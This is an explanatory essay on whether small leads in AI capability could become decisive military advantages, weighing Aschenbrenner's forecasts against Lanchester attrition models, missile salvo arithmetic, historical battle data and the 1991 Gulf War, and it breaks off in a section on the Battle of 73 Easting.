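# How small AI capability edges could become decisive military advantages

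## The claim and the terms it depends on

A military capability edge is a measurable superiority of one side's systems or skill over the other's at a given moment, such as longer-range radar, pilots with more flying hours, or software that finds more holes in an enemy's network. A lead is the time the side behind needs to reach what the side ahead can do now. Some edges have helped to end wars in weeks, while others that were just as real in tests stopped mattering once the enemy adapted to them.

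American and Chinese developers are competing to build more capable AI systems, and some writers argue that whoever stays ahead, even by a little, could gain military superiority that no rival can resist. The best-known statement of this view is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

His argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. He reasons that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers. If it set them to weapons research, it could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Robots would then take over its factories, so it would also outproduce every other country. He concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's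 technology was against Iraq in 1991, and decisive even against a nuclear deterrent. If AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), he finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be enough.

The essay's numbers are more consistent than its breathless tone might suggest. If the leader's technology advances ten years per calendar year while the follower's advances one, the gap grows by nine years annually, reaching nine years after one year, 18 after two and 27 after three. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years, so two or three years of superintelligence would produce a roughly similar lead, but one year would not.

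At the same tenfold pace, a lead of only three months is worth a little over two years of ordinary progress. To open a 20-year gap in six months, the leader would have to move at about 41 times the ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner avoids this requirement by supposing that the first superintelligences might be enough for a decisive advantage even before anyone deploys them widely, through limited drone swarms, new bioweapons or hacking that shuts down an older military.

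Small leads matter more if AI progress feeds on itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, calls the family of views that assume this the "dominance doctrine". According to that doctrine, once AI does most of the work of AI research, the better system produces its own successor sooner, so any gap between leader and follower can only grow. In the sum above, by contrast, the gap stops widening once the follower also reaches the tenfold pace. The claim about years therefore requires only fast progress, while the claim about months requires either progress that feeds on itself or a weapon that works almost immediately.

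All of these claims are forecasts. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions" that could slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike inventions. The premise still has plenty of support two years later. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

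### From a better model to a better result

Aschenbrenner moves quickly between an edge in AI models, an edge in the weapons that troops actually have, and an edge in outcomes, but a side can have one of these without the others. The usual measure of outcomes in combat is the exchange ratio, which is enemy losses divided by own losses. A force that destroys 30 tanks and loses 10 has an exchange ratio of three.

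An example shows how many steps separate the model from the ratio. Suppose an AI model proposes a battery chemistry that stores twice the energy per kilogram, enough to keep a small reconnaissance aircraft up for twelve hours instead of six. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists denser batteries for unmanned craft among the advances that could unsettle deterrence. In the research stage, chemists have to make the material and find out whether it survives more than a few charges. Engineers then have to turn a laboratory cell into a pack that tolerates cold, vibration and rough landings without catching fire. A manufacturer has to build a production line, secure the raw materials and produce ten thousand packs. Crews and mechanics also need training.

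Doctrine, an army's settled ideas about how to fight, also has to change. If its aircraft can stay up twice as long, the army needs half as many flights to watch a road all day, but the spare aircraft are useless unless staff are assigned to review their footage. Finally, the army has to use the aircraft against an enemy who has noticed the improvement. The enemy will look for a countermeasure, which is any weapon, tactic or procedure that a side adopts to cancel its opponent's edge. He might move only under trees or park decoys along the road.

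In an invented but plausible example, research takes three years, engineering one, building up production two, and training and doctrine one, for a total of seven years. If AI cuts research to three months and changes nothing else, the total falls to four and a quarter years. Making research twelve times faster therefore gets the army its batteries about 1.6 times as fast.

Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would shorten the other steps too, since robots would build and run the factories. This is coherent, but it makes the military claim depend on a second forecast, about robotics. A better reply is probably that some weapons skip most of those steps. A program for breaking into computers needs no raw materials, and copying it costs nothing. If "mere months" is right for any weapons, it is likely to be right for software like this first.

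The side with the weaker models can also gain the military advantage. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that makes loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) more likely to kill can matter more strategically than a vastly more powerful general model doing benign work. A ranking of AI models therefore cannot establish the balance of forces, because what a country gains from a model depends on the computing power, data, people and working routines it can combine with the model, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also stresses.

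### A battle, a war, the world

The meaning of "decisive" varies in this literature, and an edge that wins a battle may not settle the war. In the sense that matters for most of the historical cases, a decisive military advantage is superiority large enough to win a war against a given opponent with losses the winner accepts. The same advantage may be worthless against an enemy who is stronger or more willing to suffer.

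The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much higher bar in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same definition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds the condition that the holder can keep securing its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely. The advantage required also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

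The atomic bomb shows how far apart these bars are. It helped to end the war with Japan within days, and for four years the United States was the only country that had it. Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), disagreed about whether that was enough to dominate the world. One thought that the United States could have done so by bombing Soviet cities at once and replenishing its stock of bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it. These were amateurs arguing about a hypothetical war, but the objection is a good one, because destroying an enemy's cities is much easier than ruling the country afterwards.

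A decisive advantage has since become harder to achieve, because several states have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain before a first strike is worthwhile. The prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of launching the strike, π is its probability of success, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a 50% chance of success requires a prize of 1,020, and a 90% chance requires a prize of about 122. The paper also argues that whoever gets AGI first faces no credible second strike, which sceptics deny. Patell and Guest think it not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the holder would have to push the expected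 harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, and that requires meeting many demanding technical conditions.

Evidence for a weaker sort of decisiveness is therefore not evidence for a stronger one. Aschenbrenner's Iraq example is about beating one country's army, but he uses it to support a claim of "complete dominance".

### How smooth progress can give abrupt results

A threshold effect is a large change in outcome caused by a small change in capability near a critical value. For example, if a town sits behind a three-metre flood wall, the river can rise from one metre to 2.9 metres without doing any damage, but another 20 centimetres will flood the ground floors. Although the river rises smoothly, a plot of the damage alone would stay at zero and then jump.

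Combat has walls of this sort. A decision cycle is the sequence from observing a situation to acting on it, and the time that sequence takes. Suppose a supply truck stops for ten minutes at a time. An enemy with an eleven-minute decision cycle is too slow to attack it before it moves, but an enemy with a nine-minute cycle can. The two-minute edge, under 20% of the slower cycle, decides whether targets that stop for ten minutes are open to attack. Cutting the cycle from 30 minutes to 28 would not help, because the truck would still leave first.

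Even without a sharp threshold, small improvements in reliability can have large effects on a long chain of steps. If a parcel must pass through fifty sorting offices, and each forwards it correctly 95% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of arriving. Raising each office's reliability by four percentage points, to 99%, raises that chance to about 60%. The same arithmetic applies to any operation in which fifty steps must all succeed and mistakes can't be repaired.

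Pruet and colleagues suggest planning depth as a possible military example. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out to be traps only several decisions later. A side that can reliably think six decisions ahead will walk into a trap that closes on the seventh, and an opponent who sees eight ahead can set such traps at will. Each extra step of foresight is a modest gain, but a side gains many more options once it can see further ahead than a typical trap takes to close. Pruet and colleagues are reasoning about a mechanism and do not measure how often real campaigns contain traps of the right depth.

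The same paper distinguishes a world in which AI capabilities improve gradually as resources grow from one in which they improve abruptly, and it connects the fear of small leads with the abrupt world. The flood wall example suggests that a small lead could also be decisive when capabilities improve gradually, provided that the contest has a threshold and that it lies between the two sides' capability levels.

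The claim depends heavily on that proviso. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that people who believe in a race picture a threshold, a level of AI capability that gives a decisive advantage over anyone just below it. They find it at least as plausible that the advantage depends on the size of the gap, so that level 30 might dominate level 15 but gain nothing decisive over level 29. If there is a threshold, a small lead can be decisive, but only briefly. A follower three months behind reaches the same level three months later, so the leader has to strike or coerce before then. If the advantage depends on the gap, a small lead isn't decisive unless it grows. Defenders can also raise any threshold by developing countermeasures.

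### The case for modest effects

Many people who have run military institutions doubt that the model is the hard part. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. This is one well-placed man's judgement, but it was a common theme of their interviews with senior officials.

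Slow assimilation does not by itself erase a lead. If both sides take four years to turn a model into a fielded force, a one-year lead in models becomes a one-year lead in weapons. The lead in the field equals the lead in models plus the follower's fielding time minus the leader's. If the leader is twelve months ahead but needs 48 months to field a force, and the rival needs 36, they finish at the same time. So the slow assimilation Danzig describes hurts the leader only if the leader takes longer than the rival to field a force, or if the delay gives the rival time to do something useful.

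*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the main arguments on both sides of whether an AI lead would give a decisive military advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that catching up with the frontier may be easier than advancing it, and that a rival who fears domination might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. They rightly do not regard these points as conclusive. Better AI might also strengthen the leader's defences against theft, for example.

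Bauschard (2026) challenges the claim in *The Race to What?* by asking which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. There has not yet been a war between superintelligent powers from which to answer these questions, but older wars and present-day AI systems can at least show whether the mechanisms that would turn a small lead into a decisive one exist and how strong they are.

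To test whether small edges can be decisive, a case has to show how large the edge was before the fighting, how lopsided the result was, how long the advantage lasted, and what reduced it. Enthusiasts most often leave out the size of the edge. An exchange ratio of ten would support Aschenbrenner if it came from a slight superiority, but it is no evidence about small edges if it came from a gap of thirty years.

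## Jets against Mustangs in 1945 and the arithmetic of attrition

In the last months of the Second World War, the German Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, fought the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller fighter. The jet had a large advantage, flying roughly 100 miles an hour faster. Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces, use the case in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), which examines, among other things, whether AI will favour better weapons or more of them. They put the jet's advantage in lethality at about nine to one, according to *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a ScienceBlog news account of the report. They also calculate that three Mustangs for every jet would have been enough to cancel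 that advantage.

ScienceBlog confuses a ninefold advantage in lethality with an exchange ratio of nine. Lethality here is the rate at which one aircraft destroys enemy aircraft. If nine Mustangs meet one jet nine times as lethal as each of them, the two sides at first inflict losses at the same rate, so the exchange ratio starts at one.

The jets might have failed even if the formula were wrong, because American pilots learned to catch them during take-off and landing, when they were slow, and Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots. The outcome of the war therefore doesn't test the calculation, and the formula needs to be checked separately.

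### Two laws of attrition

The formula comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who studied how losses in battle depend on numbers and published his results in 1916. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, sets out both of his laws. Let x and y be the numbers of units on the two sides. Let a be the rate at which one y unit destroys x units, and b the rate at which one x unit destroys y units. The square law starts from these equations, in which dx/dt is the rate at which x changes:

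dx/dt = −a·y

dy/dt = −b·x

Each side loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot. This describes aimed fire in the open, where everyone can see a target and can pick another as soon as the first is destroyed. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dx/dy = a·y/(b·x), or b·x·dx = a·y·dy. Integrating from the starting numbers x₀ and y₀ gives:

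b(x₀² − x²) = a(y₀² − y²)

In a fight to the end, side x wins if b·x₀² is larger than a·y₀², so a force's fighting strength is its individual effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If a force doubles in size, it does twice the damage per minute, and each of its members is half as likely to be the next one lost. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the individual effectiveness to match its enemy.

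The linear law has the target's own numbers in the equations as well:

dx/dt = −a·x·y

dy/dt = −b·x·y

It suits two quite different kinds of fighting. In a line of sword duels, extra men have to wait for a place, so a larger army can't gang up on a smaller one. In area fire, gunners shell a wood without seeing who is in it, and each shell hits more people if the wood is full. Dividing the equations now gives dx/dy = a/b, and therefore:

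b(x₀ − x) = a(y₀ − y)

Here a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times its number of units, and the exchange ratio stays the same however many units each side brings. If one side's units are nine times as effective, the other side needs nine times as many units to match it.

The RAND report's main example is a battle between 300 superior aircraft and 950 cheaper ones, again with a ninefold difference in lethality. Under the square law, the superior force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheaper force has 950² = 902,500. The cheaper force therefore wins, but it loses about 646 aircraft and has only about 304 left after destroying all 300 opponents.

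ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". This is true of the equation, which leaves out chance, but the swarm's strength is only about 11% greater. If the superior aircraft were 10.1 times as lethal instead of nine, they would win. The choice of law matters even more, because under the linear law the superior aircraft have a strength of 2,700 against the swarm's 950 and win with about 194 survivors.

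### What a 10% edge is worth

Most of the leads in dispute between AI developers are much smaller than nine to one. If two forces of 100 units each fight to annihilation under the square law, and one is 10% more effective, the better side ends with the square root of 100² − 100²/1.1, or about 30 survivors. The weaker side has none, so the 10% edge produces a total victory if we count only survivors.

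Even a 1% edge would leave ten survivors. This is a threshold effect, because a small gain that moves a force from just below equal strength to just above it changes the outcome from total destruction to victory.

The better side wins by much less if the weaker side withdraws early. Suppose the weaker side leaves after losing 30 of its 100 units. Putting y = 70 into the square-law formula gives x ≈ 73, so the better side has lost about 27 units, only about three fewer than its opponent. The table gives the same calculation for larger edges, with each side starting with 100 units.

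| Edge in effectiveness | Better side's survivors, fight to the end, square law | The same, linear law | Better side's losses if the weaker side leaves after losing 30, square law | The same, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 30 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 58 | 33 | 19 | 20 |
| Twice as effective | 71 | 50 | 14 | 15 |
| Nine times as effective | 94 | 89 | 3 | 3 |

When one side has a small edge, the two laws predict very different results if the fight goes to the end, but almost the same result if the weaker side can withdraw. The result of 30 survivors against none depends on a long fight in which the weaker side continues even as its odds worsen. Most of the imbalance arises late, when the weaker side has few shooters left and the better side's units are in little danger.

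Commanders don't usually wait for this, but they can be forced to if they are defending an island, if the enemy has surrounded them, or if a faster opponent can stop them from getting away. An edge in speed can matter more than its effect on the exchange ratio suggests, because the faster side has more control over when the fight ends.

The weaker side can also erase a small but real edge in quality if it can build a few more aircraft. Under the square law, it needs only about 5% more units to cancel a 10% edge in effectiveness, because 1.05² is slightly more than 1.1, so 105 of its units would narrowly beat 100 of the better ones. Under the linear law, it would need 10% more.

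Losses become lopsided again over repeated battles. Suppose the weaker side withdraws from each battle after losing 30% of the units it brought, and neither side replaces its losses. Under the square law, the two sides start the second battle with about 73 and 70 units, so the better side now has an edge in numbers as well as in quality. Its exchange ratio rises from 1.12 in the first battle to 1.19 in the second and 1.94 in the fifth. After five battles, it has 34 units left and the weaker side has 17.

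The square-law formula depends only on the current numbers, so five battles with pauses follow the same curve as one long battle, and withdrawal only delays the outcome. But reinforcements arrive during the pauses. If both sides refill to 100 before every battle, each battle repeats the first, and after five battles one side has lost 150 and the other 134. A small edge compounds only if it lasts through the pauses and the losing side cannot replace its losses.

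### Missiles and the value of shooting first

Lanchester's equations treat a battle as a steady exchange of fire. Ships with missiles fight in bursts, or salvos, and Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote different equations for them. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* presents Lanchester's laws and these salvo equations as the two theories behind the rules of mass in war.

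In the simplest version, A ships fire at B ships. Each attacker launches α missiles that would hit if nobody stopped them, each defender shoots down δ missiles, and w hits put a ship out of action. The defender's losses are then:

ΔB = (α·A − δ·B)/w

The losses are zero if the defenders can shoot down everything, and can't exceed B. The same equation with the roles reversed gives the attacker's losses from the return salvo.

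In a hypothetical battle between two identical fleets of ten ships, each ship fires four missiles and can shoot down three, and two hits put it out of action. If both fleets fire at once, each launches 40 missiles and shoots down 30 of the other's. The remaining ten disable five ships on each side.

If one fleet has 10% more missiles per ship, it fires 44, of which 14 get through and disable seven ships, while it still loses five. If its defences are also 10% better, it stops 33 of the enemy's 40 missiles and loses only three and a half ships on average. Together, the two 10% edges produce an exchange ratio of two. The effect is this large because the number of missiles that get through is the number fired minus the number stopped. When those two numbers are large and nearly equal, a small change in either makes a big proportional change in the difference.

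Timing makes an even larger difference. If one of the original, identical fleets fires first and its missiles land before the other can reply, it disables five ships. The five survivors then fire 20 missiles at a fleet that can stop 30, so the fleet that fired first loses no ships.

However, the first fleet has to find the other one before it can shoot. If the second fleet detects the missiles on their way and launches before they land, the result is again five ships each. If each ship can shoot down four missiles instead of three, shooting first achieves nothing, because the defences stop the entire salvo. The numbers are invented, and they show only that a small edge could decide an exchange of missiles, not that real fleets are close enough to the threshold for this to happen. A commander who thinks his fleet is close to it can add interceptors, spread out his ships or use decoys.

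### What the records of real battles show

The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) points out that Lanchester's laws have inspired far more theory than testing. This is partly because a proper test needs daily records of both armies' strengths and losses, which are very rare.

The classic success is *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954), which applied the square law to the American capture of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. The battle suited the test because the island's defenders, about 21,500 Japanese, could neither leave nor receive reinforcements, and the Americans recorded their own landings and casualties every day. The Americans began with 54,000 troops ashore and landed 19,000 more within a week. Engel added a term for these arrivals to the first equation and looked for the two attrition rates that best reproduced the American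 numbers.

He found that each Japanese soldier put about 0.054 Americans out of action per day, or one every 18 days. Each American put about 0.011 Japanese out of action per day, or one every 94 days. The defenders were about five times as effective individually because they fought from concrete bunkers and caves in the volcanic rock, which they had spent months preparing. Under the square law, the same calculation as for the Me 262 shows that an attacker needs about 2.3 times as many troops to offset this. The Americans had about 3.4 times as many once everyone was ashore, and they destroyed the garrison.

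Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal repeated the work using R², a statistic that is 1 when a curve matches the data perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a flat line at the average. Engel's curve has an R² of 0.994. Samz had already found, in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (1972), that revised figures for the landings also fit closely.

This is less impressive than it looks, because nobody has daily figures for the Japanese losses and Engel had to calculate the Japanese side of the battle from the law he was testing. On the same data, Stymfal found that the linear law scores 0.903 and the "logarithmic law", under which an army's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's, scores 0.941. He also found a fairly wide range of other formulas that score above 0.99. The number of American troops in action changed smoothly once the landings were over,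 so many curves can fit it. When Stymfal calculated the Japanese soldiers' effectiveness day by day, it jumped around and drifted downwards, although Lanchester's equations require it to stay constant.

Later tests had records from both sides. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, studied the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg from 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945. He combined tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and soldiers into a single weighted measure of strength. He then modelled the rate of losses as dx/dt = −a·x^q·y^p, where x is the size of the target force and y is the size of the shooting force, and estimated the exponents p and q from the data. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, while the linear law has both equal to 1. The linear law fit in all four versions of his model.

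Bracken also found that his comparison of the two sides' soldiers depended on whom he counted. Allied soldiers were individually more effective when he counted only combat troops, but the two sides came out the same when he included support troops. He attributes this to the Allies putting more of their people into support, which made each combat soldier more effective. An apparent edge in skill or equipment can therefore partly reflect which troops are counted.

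Three years later Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, reanalysed the data for every day of the campaign, including air sorties, and concluded that neither of Lanchester's laws fit. According to Stymfal's review, his best model had p = 0 and q = 3, so an army's losses rose with the cube of its own size and didn't depend on the enemy's size. This is hard to believe as a law of war, but the pattern may reflect armies that suffered more when they committed more troops.

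Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain much of the disagreement. They added Kursk, a tank battle between German and Soviet forces in the summer of 1943, and searched systematically across possible exponents. Many combinations fit about equally well, so small changes in method could easily have led earlier researchers to different best fits. None of the basic laws fit either battle particularly well, and none consistently fit better than the others. Lucas and Dinges counted only the units fighting at Kursk on each day and got a clearer ranking, with an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law.

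Two further checks support the same conclusion. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) found that the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War didn't fit a square law with constant coefficients. Lanchester thought that modern weapons had moved war from the linear law to the square law. If he was right, numbers should have begun to affect exchange ratios much more strongly. The Dupuy Institute compared force ratios with exchange ratios and found no significant change between battles from 1600 to 1900 and battles from 1904 to 1991.

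Numbers can still matter. These studies mostly test large land campaigns, in which many units never meet, terrain hides targets and artillery does much of the killing by firing at areas. Aircraft in an open sky seem closer to what the square law assumes, but none of the studies tests it on air combat. Still, the square law is not an established fact about war. This weakens the case that attrition will turn a small edge in quality into a one-sided victory, because under the linear law a 10% edge leaves nine survivors, compared with 30 under the square law, even in a fight to the end. It also weakens the opposite case, that large numbers can beat high quality.

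In Bracken's general model, a force's fighting strength is its effectiveness times its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This power is two under the square law and one under the linear law. For RAND's 950 cheap aircraft to beat 300 that are nine times as lethal, it has to be at least 1.91, so the square law would have to hold almost exactly.

### Cheap aircraft and the return of numbers

Burdette and colleagues at RAND also argue that AI makes quantity cheaper. In the past, a side that chose quantity usually had to spend more in total than a side that chose quality. Every extra fighter needed a pilot, who needed years of training, an ejection seat, oxygen and a cockpit. An aircraft that flies itself needs none of this, and the air force can store it for years and test it occasionally, much as it does with missiles.

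The report compares the cost of the J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, with that of a robotic fighter resembling the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. ScienceBlog gives the estimate that a J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as the robotic fighter, so 300 J-20s would cost as much as 1,410 drones. If the superior aircraft in RAND's example cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 aircraft they defeat.

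The argument is stronger when both sides have equal budgets. To be worth its price, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as effective as a drone under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. Burdette and colleagues suspect that the Me 262's ninefold advantage is about the most anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent. If that's right, the drones win on equal budgets whenever numbers count to a power above about 1.4. That threshold is still higher than the land battles support, but much lower than 1.91.

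The price of crewed fighters also supports the argument. *Updating Augustine's Law*, a study of rising fighter costs by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the average F-35 at $140 million when it entered service in 2016, excluding research and upkeep. The Secretary of the Air Force estimated that a crewed successor would cost about $300 million. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe drones that cost orders of magnitude less than today's military platforms but are good enough for their part of a mission. They think such drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces.

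The main trouble with this argument is that it puts the number of aircraft a budget can buy into Lanchester's equations, which require the number in the fight. Range is the obvious reason the two can differ. A small aircraft carries less fuel, so it has to fly from bases nearer the enemy or spend less time over the battle. Suppose half of the 300 superior aircraft can be over the battle at any moment, but only a quarter of the 950 drones. Then 150 face about 238, and even under the square law the superior aircraft have more than three times the strength. *No Dominant Strategy*, a report by CSBA, another Washington think tank, models how many uncrewed combat aircraft the United States could keep flying from different sets of bases during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and looks for the points at which buying more aircraft makes up for buying cheaper ones.

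Sensors matter for a similar reason, since an aircraft that can't find its target has zero effectiveness, whatever it costs. Popular Science's *U.S. Military Needs More Drones, Not Better Ones* describes an earlier RAND simulation in which drones of several sizes hunted a moving target. Three small drones usually failed to match a single MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone with better sensors, and they did worse in cloud and at night. Tripling the number of drones nominally gives a ninefold gain under the square law, but it usually didn't make up for their weaker sensors.

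Payload also matters, as Small Wars Journal (2026) argues about much smaller machines, the quadcopters that soldiers steer through a video feed. Each one has limited and uneven lethality, so units need to carry many of them to the front. Marines operating in small groups with little resupply may not be able to. The same article notes that needing one pilot per drone creates a bottleneck when experienced pilots are scarce. Autonomy would remove this bottleneck, but it wouldn't make the drones lighter.

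Because of limits like these, the Mitchell Institute (2020), which studies air power, wanted the US Air Force to buy low-cost drones in significant numbers to complement stealth fighters, not to replace them. It thought the drones might be most valuable for jamming, surveillance and relaying information, because their payloads are modest. This seems reasonable given the arithmetic, since a drone that makes a fighter harder to find, or shows it where the enemy is, makes the fighter more effective without having to win a duel.

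These limits aren't fixed, and AI could ease some of them, for example by combining data from many cheap sensors. Still, RAND's argument counts against expecting a small lead in AI models to win wars. If the gain comes from building thousands of expendable aircraft, it goes to the country that can build them and reorganise its air force around them. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues conclude that the advantage might go to the side that best manages this transition rather than the one with the cleverest algorithm.

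Germany had to build every Me 262, whereas an air force can copy better software to every drone it already owns. If two countries have equal fleets of 1,000 drones and an update makes one fleet 10% more effective, the other country needs about 49 more drones under the square law, or 100 under the linear law, to restore the balance until its own programmers catch up.

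## The 1991 Gulf War: technology multiplied by skill

Lanchester's equations give each tank or aircraft a fixed effectiveness. The 1991 Gulf War suggests that effectiveness can change enormously with the enemy's mistakes. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and in January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing the Iraqi forces there. After more than five weeks, the coalition sent in ground troops, who routed the Iraqi army in about 100 hours.

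In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years, which consisted of guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that could see further at night and through dust. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

### Checking the figures

Aschenbrenner puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. *Victory Misunderstood*, by the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996), puts coalition losses lower, at 15 tanks and 240 dead among 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Aschenbrenner's totals may include fatal accidents and damaged tanks.

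The causes of the tank losses are also uncertain. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, cites Army figures of 23 destroyed or damaged M1 Abrams, the US Army's main tank. Nine of these were destroyed, seven by friendly fire and two by the Americans themselves to prevent their capture. By this count, Iraqi fire destroyed none. But Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, writes that Iraqi gunners killed four Abrams in a single battle and at least one of them burned out.

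Nobody has a reliable figure for the Iraqi dead. The Pentagon's final report to Congress didn't include one, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses."

Aschenbrenner's claim that the coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers has weaker support. It is consistent with figures from the time. An end-of-war table in a US Navy file, published by the archive GulfLINK (1996), lists 545,000 Iraqi troops against about 530,000 allied ones, and 4,230 Iraqi tanks against 3,360. But the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a later study commissioned by the US Air Force, estimated that Iraq had only 200,000 to 220,000 troops in the theatre when the ground war began. If that is right, the coalition had nearly four times as many people there, though many of them never fought on the ground.

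Iraq plausibly lost more than 3,000 tanks. Biddle reports that bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the theatre and left about 2,000, which implies that aircraft destroyed roughly 1,800. VII Corps, the coalition's strongest armoured force, then destroyed up to 1,350 more. Aircraft therefore destroyed more than half of the tanks, so 3,000 to 31 is not an exchange ratio for tank battles. But VII Corps alone destroyed up to 2,574 tanks and armoured troop carriers and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, an exchange ratio of about 70 to 1.

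### The Battle of 73 Easting

Researchers know VII Corps' Battle of 73 Easting in unusual detail because the US Army and two research organisations surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants, and then rebuilt the fighting vehicle by vehicle on a computer. The battle is named after a line on the map of an almost featureless stretch of desert.

On the afternoon of 26 February, in a sandstorm, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment met a brigade of the Tawakalna Division, part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-trained force. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles, made up of Abrams tanks and Bradleys, which are lightly armoured vehicles that carry scouts or infantry. The Americans' job was to find the Iraqi defences and hold the defenders in place for the heavier divisions following behind. The Iraqi force was larger and was defending a front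 15 kilometres long.

Captain H.R. McMaster's troop of nine Abrams and 12 Bradleys attacked as soon as it found the main Iraqi position. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The neighbouring troops did much the same, and that night the Americans repelled an Iraqi counterattack. In all, Iraq lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. The Americans lost a second vehicle, apparently to friendly fire.

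The Abrams had thermal sights, which detect heat and so work in darkness and blowing sand. In the storm, they let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis. A tank advancing at 20 kilometres an hour takes nearly five minutes to cover that distance, and it can shoot the whole time at an enemy who can't see it. In Lanchester's terms, the Iraqis' effectiveness was zero until the gap closed. The Abrams' gun could hit with its first shot at 3,000 metres, and the regiment's crews hit with 182 of 215 shots, or 85%, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres.

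Iraqi mistakes made this easier. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil, but the Republican Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles. The piles were the only landmarks on a flat plain, so they gave away the position of every tank behind them. They didn't protect the tanks either, because American shells went through the sand and the vehicle and out the other side. The brigade had laid no systematic minefields and dug no ditches to slow an attacker, and its artillery did almost nothing.

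It also had no warning. The Americans apparently destroyed the few Iraqi observation posts before they could report, and no Iraqi commander treated the posts' silence as a sign of attack. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned that it was dangerous to sit in a tank, so many vehicles were empty or only partly crewed. When the first shells landed, many of the men thought it was another air raid and ran to their shelters. A captured lieutenant said he first realised he was under attack when the turret of the next tank blew off. In one American troop's sector, 18 minutes passed before anyone saw the Iraqis fire back.

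### Why no single cause is enough

Biddle wants to explain why the coalition lost so few people. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a famously one-sided victory.

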